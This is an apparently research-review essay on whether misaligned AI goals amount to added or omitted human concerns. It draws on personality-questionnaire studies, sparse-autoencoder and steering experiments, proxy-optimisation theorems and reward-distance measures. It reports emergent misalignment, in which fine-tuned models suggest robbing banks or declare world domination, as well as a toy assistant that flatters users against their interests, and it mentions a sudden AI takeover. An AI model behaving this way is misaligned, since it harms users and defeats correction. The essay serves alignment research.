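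In the largest recent study, language models failed a more basic test of consistency. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-question personality inventory to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. About half the questions on each trait are worded so that agreeing indicates less of the trait. People who agree with "I worry about things" tend to disagree with "I keep my cool", and across the whole neuroticism scale the correlation between the two sets of questions was −0.82. Among the models it was +0.68, meaning that a model that agreed with one set tended to agree with the other too.

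Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models to this preference for one end of the scale, compared with 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people. Five of the models answered every question with the same number. The bias was weaker in proprietary models but still substantial, even in leading ones such as GPT-5.4. The study covered personality and attitudes to risk, so it doesn't directly show that value questionnaires have the same problem.

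Small changes in format also affect models' answers. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 small models on two personality questionnaires. In most of them, rewording the instructions or changing the symbols for the answer options shifted the answers more than paraphrasing the question did.

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 35 people and 12 language models to rank 140 moral statements based on Schwartz's nineteen values. Each participant had to place a fixed number of statements at each of nine levels of priority, so none could agree with everything. The people's rankings yielded three factors, which the researchers named Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty and Accountability.

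To compare these with a model's factors, Zheng and colleagues first rotated the human axes to fit the model's as closely as possible, so that a model would not score poorly just for using different axes. The best match was only 0.37, where 1 would be perfect. Two models gave the same ranking every time, which left no variation to analyse.

The weak match is hard to interpret, however, because the human factors describe differences between people, while each model's factors describe differences between ten runs of the same model. These could have different structures even if the model's typical ranking were quite similar to people's. But a simpler comparison of typical rankings also found little agreement, with a median correlation of 0.14 between a model and the human factor it most resembled.

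*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It examines directions inside a language model associated with each of Schwartz's ten values. For each value, part of the direction was the same whether the model expressed the value unprompted or on request. These common parts fell into roughly the circular order that Schwartz's theory predicts. This suggests that the model had learned how human values relate to one another, which it could do without sharing them.

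Failing a strict test of invariance also doesn't make an AI's values inhuman, because groups of people fail such tests too. *GYROval* (2026) describes a dispute over an index of "emancipative values" in which one researcher found that only the questions on reproductive choice measured the same thing across countries. The index's creator rejects the strict requirement. If the requirement is right, though, people in different countries may not share a single list of values to compare an AI's with.

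### Asking the models for their own list

An alternative is to derive the list from the AI. In an early attempt, *Beyond Human Norms*, Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) asked more than 30 language models, under various settings, for words that described the models' values. The 525 combinations of model and settings produced 197 distinct terms, which the researchers sorted by factor analysis and similarity of meaning into three dimensions: competence, character and integrity. Two values from Schwartz's list, hedonism and tradition, had little relevance to the models.

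Judged by Schwartz's list, these models therefore seem to omit two human values. The models' own list includes a prominent concern for competence, which covers accuracy and usefulness to users. Biedma and colleagues note that this concern partly resembles Schwartz's achievement and power, so it is unclear whether to call it an addition.

The list also changed with training. Models trained only to predict text, and not to act as assistants, produced 564 distinct words, including "family" and "faith". These fell into four dimensions much like Schwartz's broad groups. The assistants' narrower list may therefore show how developers teach them to describe themselves. The models are now old, and a model's description of itself is weak evidence of what guides its behaviour.

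A later project, *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025), collected 123 values and checked them against 512 real conversations between people and chatbots. Schwartz's ten values covered 93 per cent of the conversations, so a short human list leaves out fairly little. But the average conversation involved about 48 of the 123 values. Because the values overlap so much, an AI that lacked one broad concern could appear to lack dozens of narrow ones.

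### What a low score can mean

Suppose a person and an AI both average 2 on a 1-to-5 scale for statements such as "I care how other people feel". For statements such as "other people's troubles don't interest me", the person averages 4 and the AI averages 2. Meyer and colleagues' method estimates the trait by subtracting the second average from the first, halving the result, and adding it to the scale's midpoint of 3. The person's estimate is 3 + (2 − 4)/2 = 2, a low level of concern. The AI's is 3 + (2 − 2)/2 = 3, which is neither high nor low. The AI's first score was low because it tends to choose low numbers, so if the questionnaire had included only the first kind of statement, concern for others would have looked like a value the AI omits.

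Correcting for this bias doesn't guarantee that anything coherent remains. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared answers from 365 people with about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, which looks like an alarming added concern. But its cruelty scores rose with its scores for honesty and humility (a correlation of 0.40), whereas in people they fell (−0.33). On the questionnaire that measured cruelty, the model's answers had too little in common to justify factor analysis. Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the trait may not exist in the model at all, in which case its scores don't measure it.

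A low score can also reflect how a model has learned to describe itself. Biedma and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked whether sanctity matters to it, answers that it has no inherent sacredness. The same model might still advise a user against building a car park over a cemetery, for the same reasons a person would give.

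## Whether the AI's internal workings settle the question

A questionnaire records only what a model writes about itself, but researchers can also inspect and change the network, which suggests a test. If removing an internal component restores the intended behaviour, the error was an addition. If they have to add something new to restore it, the error was an omission. A developer could run this test on the flattering assistant without first settling on a list of human values.

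### Directions in a network

As a language model reads, each layer of the network represents every word, or piece of a word, as a list of thousands of numbers called activations. These numbers pick out a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, just as two numbers pick out a point on a map. Many researchers think models represent features of a text as directions in this space. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) write the activations for a text x as z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + ..., where each a is the direction for one feature and each z measures how strongly the text has that feature. A headline about a one-sided Wimbledon final might have features for tennis, England and a decisive victory.

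Researchers strengthen a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model runs, a method they call steering. If h stands for the activations and v for the direction, the model continues with h + αv, and a negative α weakens the feature. To remove a feature, they measure how far the activations extend along v and subtract that component.

The toy assistant shows how the removal test can go wrong. Suppose its activations record the user's pleasure, a, and her long-run prospects, b, along two directions at right angles, but its choices depend only on the number recorded for pleasure. A developer removes the direction in which a rises and b falls by the same amount. Both recorded numbers then become (a + b)/2. The assistant's score for honesty rises from 2 to 5 and its score for flattery falls from 9 to 0.5. It stops flattering her, so by the removal test it had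 an added concern.

Another developer removes nothing and gives b as much weight as a in the assistant's choices. The scores are now 10 for honesty and 1 for flattery, so this repair works too, and it implies that the assistant had omitted a concern. The developers now have the same disagreement about the network that they had about the list of features. To settle it, they would need to know which directions are the network's real components.

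### Why the data do not pick out the components

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that data alone can't identify the independent factors behind a set of pictures, such as an object's shape, size and position. They studied programs that try to recover these factors from unlabelled pictures. A program succeeds if a change in one factor changes only one part of its representation.

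Their theorem applies to any two or more independent factors that vary continuously. Infinitely many other sets of factors are equally independent and would produce exactly the same data, but with every new factor depending on every old one. For example, suppose a and b are independent and follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. Then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and follow that curve, so a program given only the data could not determine which pair had produced them.

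This resembles the problem of rotating the axes in factor analysis, but it is harder to solve. Statisticians can often recover the right axes if the factors do not follow bell curves and the data are simple weighted sums of them. Locatello and colleagues allow more complicated relations between factors and data. One can then stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate the axes and undo the stretching, all without changing the distribution of the data.

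They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods and 50 random starting points for each setting. On average, the method explained 37 per cent of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. The method and its main setting together explained 59 per cent, and the random starting point explained the rest. The researchers found no reliable way to tell a good run from a bad one without labels.

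Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that the task can be done. Real data may have a structure that a program can exploit if it makes the right assumptions. But anyone who claims to have found a network's real components is relying on such an assumption, and other people can question it.

### What sparsity adds

Researchers studying language models usually assume sparsity, meaning that only a few of a very large number of features are present in any one text. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to learn a dictionary of directions and rebuild each set of activations from as few of them as possible. Sparsity can favour one list of features over another. If most replies changed either the user's pleasure or her prospects but not both, describing each of those replies would take one entry from the list (a, b) but two from the list (s, d).

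In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether these dictionaries contain a unique and complete set of features that do not break down further. They took features from a large dictionary and added them to a smaller one. Some helped the smaller dictionary rebuild the activations more accurately, which showed that it had been missing information. Others made it less accurate because they duplicated information it already had.

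They then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the dictionary, to describe its 49,152 features using 2,304 more basic ones. The feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the original feature out of five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. However, the basic features accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in the original directions, so the feature for Einstein may carry information that its parts leave out.

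Sparsity can even lead a dictionary to combine features. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each coloured shape, and need only one for the blue square. A large dictionary might likewise have a single feature for comforting a frightened user by endorsing her fears, while a smaller one has separate features for comfort and endorsement. A developer could remove the harmful combination using the large dictionary, but with the small one she would have to weaken endorsement everywhere.

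Dictionaries of the same size can also differ, because training starts from random numbers. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that fewer than 4 per cent of features in one dictionary had a match in another trained on the same model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the others. Both studies used the same threshold for how similar two directions had to be to match. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* counted only pairs in which each feature was the other's closest match. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since Gerasimov and colleagues found almost the same matches when they required one-to-one pairs. The two studies also used different models and dictionaries.

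The features that fail to reappear are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features from different runs cover much the same region of the space but divide it differently, as two people might draw different axes on the plane that contains a and b. The unstable features also matter less than the stable ones. Removing them did far less damage, even when four times as many were removed, and many responded only to fragments of words or to punctuation. If values correspond to stable features, the differences between dictionaries may not affect them much.

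Peng and colleagues give a stronger argument that networks have real components. They assume that every set of activations is an exact sum of at most K features from some dictionary, that one can work out from the activations which features are present, and that the features occur in varied enough combinations. They prove that no other dictionary of the same size does as well, and that any dictionary with fewer features must sometimes use at least twice as many features to describe a text.

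They give the example of a person who looks out of her window every day and sees a tree beside a pavement. She could save effort by inventing one word for both. But to describe a tree on its own, she would need that word and a second one that means "without the pavement", so she would do better with separate words for the tree and the pavement.

If the theory is right, features in small dictionaries should persist in larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that convert texts into lists of numbers. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features, about 70 per cent of the features had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionaries grew, then came back in the largest.

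This is good evidence that dictionaries are not arbitrary, though many features have no match. The theorem also assumes that an exact sparse dictionary exists. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether sparse autoencoders learn the kind of dictionary that makes a unique answer possible.

The need for many combinations is a particular problem for values. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that no method could separate two features that always occur together. Approval and help almost always occurred together in the flattering assistant's training.

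### A persona that spreads

Researchers have come closest to running the removal test with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small, specialised dataset) to write insecure code and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

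*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. The researchers trained one model only on bad advice about car maintenance. When a user said he needed money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

They looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder that had 2.1 million features. Using 44 prompts, they measured how much each feature's average activation had risen after fine-tuning, then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features that had risen most. They focused on the ten that controlled the bad behaviour most strongly. The strongest responds mainly to the speech of morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". When they added its direction to the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically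 evil character. When they subtracted it from the misaligned models, malicious answers became much rarer. The change in this feature also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

Soligo and colleagues reached a similar result in 2025 with a single direction. They extracted it from one misaligned model and used it to suppress misbehaviour in other models trained on different data.

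By the removal test, these models seem to have an added component. But Wang and colleagues searched only among features that had become more active, so their method was unlikely to find an omission. Subtracting a fixed amount of a direction can also push the activations past the point where the feature is absent, which may amount to adding the feature's opposite rather than only removing the feature.

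In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for both increases and decreases in the activity of models' internal features. They fine-tuned four smaller models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, after which between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions became more active, while features for refusal, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant became less active.

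They then tried both kinds of repair. The table shows results for models that had learned from harmful medical advice.

| Model | Repair | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | weaken "megalomaniacal declarations" | 27.5% | about 1% |
| Gemma 2 | strengthen "polite uncertainty markers" | 27.5% | 1.25% |
| Llama 3.1 | strengthen a feature for the assistant's role | 22.9% | 1.7% |
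| Qwen 2.5 | strengthen "safety consent warning" | 20.7% | 2.5% |

For Gemma 2, weakening one feature worked about as well as strengthening another, so the removal test supports both the verdict that a value was added and the verdict that one was omitted. Neither repair added anything new, because the features Vetter and colleagues strengthened were already in the model. If the model lacked a concern, it still had the concept, like Yudkowsky's mind without boredom.

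The success with "polite uncertainty markers" suggests that a feature can be useful for changing a model's behavior without being the concern that somebody added or left out. Hedging is probably part of a whole manner of speaking that the model associates with well-behaved assistants. Few people would conclude that a harmful model was simply missing a concern for polite hedging.

The same caution applies to the "toxic persona", which people named after looking at the texts that activate it. A network's categories can differ from human ones. In *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) found that one early language model, ELMo, clearly separated people from other named things, while another, BERT, grouped people with places and nationalities.

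Steering with features chosen at random from the same pool almost never caused coherent misalignment, so the choice of feature matters for causing it. Vetter and colleagues did not make the same comparison for curing misalignment. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the features that caused the most misalignment when strengthened did not reliably cure it when weakened. If such a feature were the added concern, one would expect it to do both.

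Wang and colleagues found that different bad datasets led to different kinds of misbehaviour, and that no single feature reproduced any of these patterns exactly, so it is also too simple to speak of one added persona. The toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while a feature for sarcasm and satire led to factual errors.

### One axis with two descriptions

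*The Assistant Axis* (2026) links a language model's default persona as a helpful assistant to a single direction in its activations. Users can deliberately prompt a model away from the assistant end of this direction, and the model can also drift away during certain kinds of ordinary conversation.

If the toxic persona lay at exactly the opposite end of the axis from the assistant, subtracting the toxic direction would be the same operation as adding the assistant direction. No experiment could then show whether the model had too much of the toxic persona or too little of the assistant.

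The two directions are probably not exact opposites. Suppose, for illustration, that subtracting one unit of the toxic direction moves the activations 0.8 units towards the assistant end of the axis and 0.6 units at right angles to it. Researchers could test the effect of each movement separately. If only the movement along the axis improved the model's behaviour, "less toxic" and "more like an assistant" would describe the same repair. If the sideways movement also helped, the toxic persona would involve more than a weak assistant persona.

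Existing evidence gives some support to the view that fine-tuning brings in a persona. Moving a model away from the assistant end does not by itself determine which character it becomes. Steering Gemma 2 with its three strongest features produced three kinds of answer to the same prompt, all less like an assistant's: a declaration of world domination, rules for how men and women should behave, and an attempt to rally the masses.

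On the other hand, strengthening the assistant's role in Llama greatly reduced the misbehaviour without targeting any particular bad character. That would make sense if the assistant persona normally suppresses other personas and fine-tuning had weakened it. Vetter and colleagues suggest another possibility, that fine-tuning links the assistant role to a persona the model already had. In that case, the model has gained a connection between two existing components without gaining or losing a persona.

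The choice of tool also affects which description seems natural. A feature in a sparse autoencoder has an activation of zero or above, so it makes sense to call the feature absent when its activation is zero, and researchers who use this tool tend to describe features as appearing and disappearing. A position on an axis can always move further in either direction, and its zero point depends on where researchers decide to measure from, so those who work with an axis tend to talk about more and less.

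All these experiments compare models with other models. A feature that became more active during fine-tuning is an addition relative to the same model before fine-tuning, or to a model that learned from good advice. But an added concern is one that people lack, and many people are sarcastic or interested in power.

### Cheese and the corner

The separation is clearer in a much simpler network that Turner and colleagues examined in an earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). The network moves a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right-hand corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

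The researchers recorded the network's activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it. Subtracting the difference made the mouse behave largely as if the cheese were not there. They could also strengthen its pull towards the corner by using a different direction in the activations. Both changes made the mouse worse at fetching cheese, but they suggest that the network had separate components for the cheese and the corner rather than a single axis between them.

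"An added concern for the corner" therefore describes this network better than "an added toxic persona" describes the language models, but the description still depends on what the designers wanted. The training mazes fitted "go to the corner" about as well as "go to the cheese", and a designer who had wanted the mouse in the corner would call the interest in cheese the addition. The components were also not neatly organized. Turner and colleagues found that 11 parts of the network tracked the cheese, with some redundancy, and that changing them only partly controlled where the mouse went.

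### When only one repair works

A successful intervention shows that changing a particular component is enough to correct the behaviour in the situations tested. The verdict it supports is relative to the components researchers tried. Both kinds of repair worked on the toy assistant and on Gemma 2, so the test doesn't favour either label.

The test is more informative when only one kind of repair works. For example, the AI discussed earlier uses paperclips only to break ties, and its interest in them was a pure addition under every redescription of outcomes. Removing that interest restores the human ranking. Strengthening the AI's concern for what humans want does not, because outcomes that humans rank equally remain tied however much weight that concern has, and the AI still uses paperclips to choose between them.

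In the opposite case, the flattering assistant's network records how pleased the user is but has no information about her prospects. Its activations then contain no direction in which her pleasure rises and her prospects fall. Removing a direction cannot make the assistant consider her savings. To do that, it has to learn something new, as does the assistant that cannot tell comfort from endorsement.

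An assistant that knew about the user's prospects and ignored them could make exactly the same choices as one that knew nothing about them. Examining the network can therefore reveal a difference that the ranking of outcomes doesn't show. But the difference is in what the AI represents, and a developer who found that the assistant represented the user's prospects could still make either repair.

Failed repairs are harder to interpret than successful ones. If researchers strengthen many features and none corrects the behaviour, they may have missed the right one, or their dictionary may have split it among several. Wang and colleagues steered with only 1,000 of 2.1 million features, all from one layer. Successful repairs also provide limited evidence. Vetter and colleagues judged each repair by 30 answers to each of eight questions, so two repairs that both bring the rate of misaligned answers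 close to 1 per cent could leave models that behave very differently elsewhere.

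## What the label predicts about outcomes under strong optimisation

A flaw that does little harm in a chatbot could do a great deal in a more powerful AI. Developers would like to predict that harm, and the labels "added" and "omitted" seem to help. Omission seems the more dangerous error, because one would expect an AI that omits a human concern to sacrifice it completely for whatever the AI does care about. One would expect an AI with every human concern and one extra to spend a share of its resources on the extra one and otherwise do what people want.

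### When a goal leaves something out

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the prediction about omission. Russell wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result of this kind. In its model, the state of the world has L attributes, each measured by a number, and human utility, U, rises whenever any attribute rises. A constraint function, C, measures the resources a state uses, and a state is possible only if C is at most zero. C also rises with every attribute, so once resources run out, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

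People can't write down everything they care about, so they give a robot a proxy utility that depends on only J of the L attributes and increases with each of them. The robot changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, until proxy utility is as high as it can get. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the robot behaves.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound. Suppose one of these attributes were still above its bound. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. Proxy utility would therefore not yet be at its highest, so this can't be the final state.

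That may not harm people, but the second theorem gives a condition under which it does. For every level of human utility, however low, the states that C allows and that are at least that good must form a compact set when the lower bounds are ignored. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. By the theorem, this condition holds exactly when incomplete proxies can do unlimited damage. For any proxy, any attribute it leaves out and any level of utility, the robot brings people down to that level or below if the attribute's lower bound is low enough.

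The proviso matters, as an example from Neth shows. People care equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y. The constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither attribute can fall below zero, and the robot maximises happiness alone. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. The robot ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This leaves people worse off if the robot started from 3 of each, but slightly better off if it started from 2 of each. If beauty could fall to −10 instead, the final total would be about −5.7.

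Neth concludes that the compactness condition is too weak, because it does not guarantee any loss when the lower bounds are high. He also considers it too strong, because it fails for every utility function that has a limit to how bad things can get. One can compress the utility in his example into the range between 0 and 1 without changing the order of outcomes. The robot then does the same thing, and people still rank the result below the best state, but the condition no longer holds.

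Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Human utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers use those two as the proxy for utility. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 and the other two attributes at 6 (these starting values are invented), for a total of 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement, the total can climb to its maximum of 20, when all four are at 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the others are at zero, which lowers the total to about 14.1.

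The same rise and fall appears outside this model. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in a wide range of simulated environments, optimising an imperfect proxy beyond some critical point often lowers performance on the true objective.

The recommendation example also shows that omitting an attribute isn't always ruinous. A proxy with three of the four attributes would lose 13 per cent of the best total, one with two would lose 29 per cent, and one with a single attribute would lose half. Lower bounds make no difference here. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity or well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, and the system has no reason to do it. For the same reason, the example doesn't strictly meet the theorems' requirement that C rise with every attribute.

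### Whether trade-offs favour one list

The theorems apply only if people describe the world with a suitable list of attributes. Suppose that the restaurant owner's pleasure, a, and her prospects, b, can't fall below zero, and that a² + b² can't exceed 100. Her friends' utility is a + b, but the assistant maximises only a, so a ends at 10 and b at zero, as the first theorem predicts.

The model does not allow the list (s, d), where s = a + b and d = a − b, because the friends' utility is s, which does not rise with d. On the list (b, d), the friends' utility rises with both attributes, but so does the assistant's, which is b + d, so the assistant has omitted nothing. The assistant still drives b to zero, even though it prefers more b to less when d is held fixed, so an AI can reduce something to a minimum without being indifferent to it.

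We might be able to choose a list by looking at the possible trade-offs, which depend on what the AI can bring about and not on the words we use. Here the possible outcomes fill a quarter of a circle with two straight edges, one where a is zero and one where b is zero. One reason to prefer the list (a, b) is that it gives each edge its own attribute. On the list (b, d), the edge where a is zero becomes the edge where b + d is zero, so the lower bound on d depends on b.

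But the edges depend on the AI's powers and circumstances, which can change. If an insurer guaranteed that her total, s, would never fall below 5, the possible outcomes would have a new edge along which s is constant. There would then be as much reason to list s as to list a or b, even though nobody's values had changed.

Away from the edges, the trade-offs rule out far fewer lists of attributes. In Neth's example, one could replace happiness (x) and beauty (y) with p = 2x − y and q = 2y − x. Human utility is then p + q, and both utility and the use of resources still rise with each attribute. The robot that cares only about happiness has the utility (2p + q)/3, so on this list it cares about everything people do, but with the wrong weights. Only the lower bounds give a reason to reject this list. The theorem about unlimited damage assumes that those bounds are very low, in states far from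 any that people have seen.

Trade-offs therefore give some reason to prefer a list for predicting what a particular AI will do in a particular setting, but they don't show that the items on the list are what people value.

### The same label with very different losses

Even if everyone agrees on a list, calling a value added or omitted doesn't determine how much people lose. In the toy calculations below, the loss is the share of the best achievable human utility that people lose when the AI gets the outcome it prefers. In the first three rows, a and b are never negative. In the last three, the AI divides 100 units of a resource between h, which people care about, and e, which they don't.

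| Error | Human utility | AI's utility | Limit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| omits b | a + b | a | a + b ≤ 10 | 0% |
| omits b | a + b | a | a² + b² ≤ 100 | 29% |
| omits b | √(ab) | a | a + b ≤ 10 | 100% |
| adds e | √h | √h + min(e, 1) | h + e = 100 | 0.5% |
| adds e | √h | √h + √e | h + e = 100 | 29% |
| adds e | √h | √h + e | h + e = 100 | 95% |

In all three omissions, the AI chooses a = 10 and b = 0, so the prediction about the omitted concern is correct every time. How much people lose depends on whether a can replace b. When human utility is a + b and a unit of each takes the same resources, 10 of one is as good as 5 of each, so people lose nothing. When utility is still a + b but the limit is on a² + b², each further unit of a takes more resources than the last, so producing only a is wasteful. The best outcome has about 7.1 of each and a total of 14.1, but people get 10. When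 human utility is √(ab), no amount of a makes up for having no b. The best outcome, with 5 of each, has a utility of 5, and the AI's choice has a utility of zero.

People can lose nothing even when the proxy omits an attribute they value, if the two attributes count unequally. Neth gives an example in which human utility is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and x + y cannot exceed 5. Putting all 5 units into y maximises both utility and the proxy.

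For the additions, the loss depends on how quickly the AI's interest in e declines as it gets more. An AI that values only the first unit, like one that wants at least one paperclip, uses one unit for e and leaves 99 for people. An AI whose interest in e declines at the same rate as people's interest in h divides the resource equally. An AI that values every unit of e equally allocates resources to h only while √h rises by more than 1 per unit. It stops at a quarter of a unit, so human utility is 0.5 instead of 10, even though this AI values h as much as people do.

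Swapping the human's and the AI's utilities in the last three rows turns each addition into an omission of e and changes the losses to 8.7, 29 and 90 per cent. For the same pair of utilities, omission is worse than addition in one case, equally bad in another and slightly less bad in the third.

More resources can make the difference larger. If the AI that wants one unit of e has 10,000 units to divide instead of 100, people lose only 0.005 per cent of the best outcome. With the same 10,000 units, they still lose 29 per cent under the AI that values √e, and 99.5 per cent under the one that values e without limit. Giving the human concern a greater weight helps only up to a point. An AI that maximises 20√h + e puts all of the first 100 units into h, so people lose nothing and a test with no more than 100 units would not reveal the added concern. With 10,000 units, it still puts only 100 into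 h, and people lose 90 per cent.

All of this assumes that h and e compete for the same resource. If the AI made e from something people had no use for, even an unlimited interest in e would leave them no worse off. Competition also drives an omitted concern to its minimum in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because lowering the concern frees something the robot can use.

The percentages also depend on how one measures human utility. If human utility were h instead of √h, people would rank these outcomes in the same order, but an AI that maximised √h + √e would reduce their utility by 50 per cent instead of 29. Measuring the loss therefore requires knowing how much better some outcomes are than others, as well as which are better.

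Changing the list of features, by contrast, does not change the losses. In the second row of the table, the assistant omits b. Under the list (s, d), the same assistant adds d, and people still lose 29 per cent. The AI's ranking and the set of possible outcomes determine what it will do, and human utility determines how bad that is. None of these depends on the list, so once a developer knows them, the label can't improve the prediction.

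### When a wrong goal is safe to maximise

A developer rarely knows all that, but it may be enough to know a limit on how far the AI's utility can differ from human utility. Suppose u is human utility, v is the AI's, and they differ by at most a small amount, ε, on every possible outcome. The AI chooses the outcome with the highest v. At worst, v overrates that outcome by ε and underrates the best outcome for humans by ε, so people lose at most 2ε. If the best outcome scores 10 and ε is 0.1, they lose at most 0.2, or 2 per cent.

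Adding a constant to v doesn't change the AI's choices, so people can lose at most the amount by which the gap v − u varies. For the AI that wants one unit of e, the gap varies between 0 and 1, so people can lose at most 1 point out of 10, and they actually lose 0.05. For the AI that maximises √h + e, the gap varies by 100 points, so this argument doesn't rule out people losing all 10.

People who make this argument conclude that proxy goals are dangerous when they generalise badly, as the drive to flatter does, and are far off in unfamiliar situations. A goal can be slightly wrong everywhere and still do little damage. This holds whether the mismatch comes from something the goal includes or something it leaves out.

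An AI is safe if its utility is close to human utility for every outcome, but it can also be safe without this. An AI whose utility was exactly twice human utility would score many outcomes very differently from people but would still always choose what they wanted. Large errors can also be harmless if they are rare enough. If a proxy is true utility plus an independent random error, selecting hard for the proxy can still lead to excellent outcomes, as long as extremely good outcomes are more common than extremely large errors.

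It is also hard to know that an AI's goal is close to human utility for every outcome the AI can bring about. A more capable AI can bring about more outcomes, including ones where what people approve of differs from what helps them, so an error that is tolerable in one system may be intolerable in its successor. The argument assumes that human utility has a definite value for each outcome. Where people's preferences are underdefined, as Armstrong believes some are, there is no fact about whether the AI's utility is close to theirs.

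### Fragility as sensitivity

Yudkowsky's claim that losing a single value can make the future worthless is often called the fragility of value. One participant in the debate has argued that people talk past each other because they treat fragility as something human values either have or lack. He regards it as a measure of how much a particular change to an AI's motives would alter the value of the outcome, given everything else about the situation.

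On this view, one first has to specify the change. Altering the examples from which an AI learns its values may lead to much less glaring mistakes than deleting boredom from a written list of values. Some sceptics compare the standard examples of omission to describing a face and forgetting that it has nostrils, a mistake that a system trained on pictures of faces would be unlikely to make.

The outcome also depends on what happens after the change. An AI that always picks the outcome it ranks highest may do great harm with a goal that would be fairly safe in an AI that picked at random from its better options. If an AI gains influence gradually, much depends on whether people can correct it faster than its influence grows. Two people may agree about how wrong an AI's values are but disagree about fragility only because one expects a sudden takeover and the other expects years of adjustment.

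A critic replied that the definition should not include the rest of the situation. He would rather choose a measure of distance and ask whether value is fragile under that measure, so that the answer can be reused in many scenarios. He added that two goals may be close in human concepts but far apart in an AI's.

The two then worked towards a shared picture based on how sharply human utility falls from its best point in each direction. For example, suppose utility near the best outcome is 100 − x² − y²/100. A mistaken goal that moves the world 5 units along x lowers utility by 25, while one that moves it 5 units along y lowers it by only 0.25. If the AI's circumstances allow it to change only y, a badly wrong goal may do almost no harm. But how sharply utility falls depends on the units. If we measure y in units ten times as large, utility falls equally fast in both directions. The directions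 then differ only in how far the AI can move the world along each, which again depends on its powers.

### Measuring distance without a list of concerns

Researchers who train AI systems by reward have developed measures of the distance between reward functions that don't require anyone to list concerns. A reward function gives a number to each step an agent takes from one state of the world to another, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why subtracting one reward function from another doesn't give a good measure of distance. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers greatly but leaves the ranking of policies the same. A reward function with tiny rewards is numerically close to its negative, but the two rank policies in opposite orders.

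Some other differences have no effect on behaviour. Suppose a robot receives a bonus on entering a room and loses it on leaving. With the right adjustment for time, this changes the rewards for individual steps but not which policy is best. This "potential shaping" adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ gives each state a number and γ discounts later rewards.

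*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores such differences. To calculate it, researchers convert each reward function to a standard form that removes any shaping, then find the correlation, ρ, between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of states and actions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 if the standard forms agree perfectly and 1 if they are opposites. In experiments, the distance between a learned reward function and the true one predicted how well an agent trained on the learned one would perform, even in new environments.

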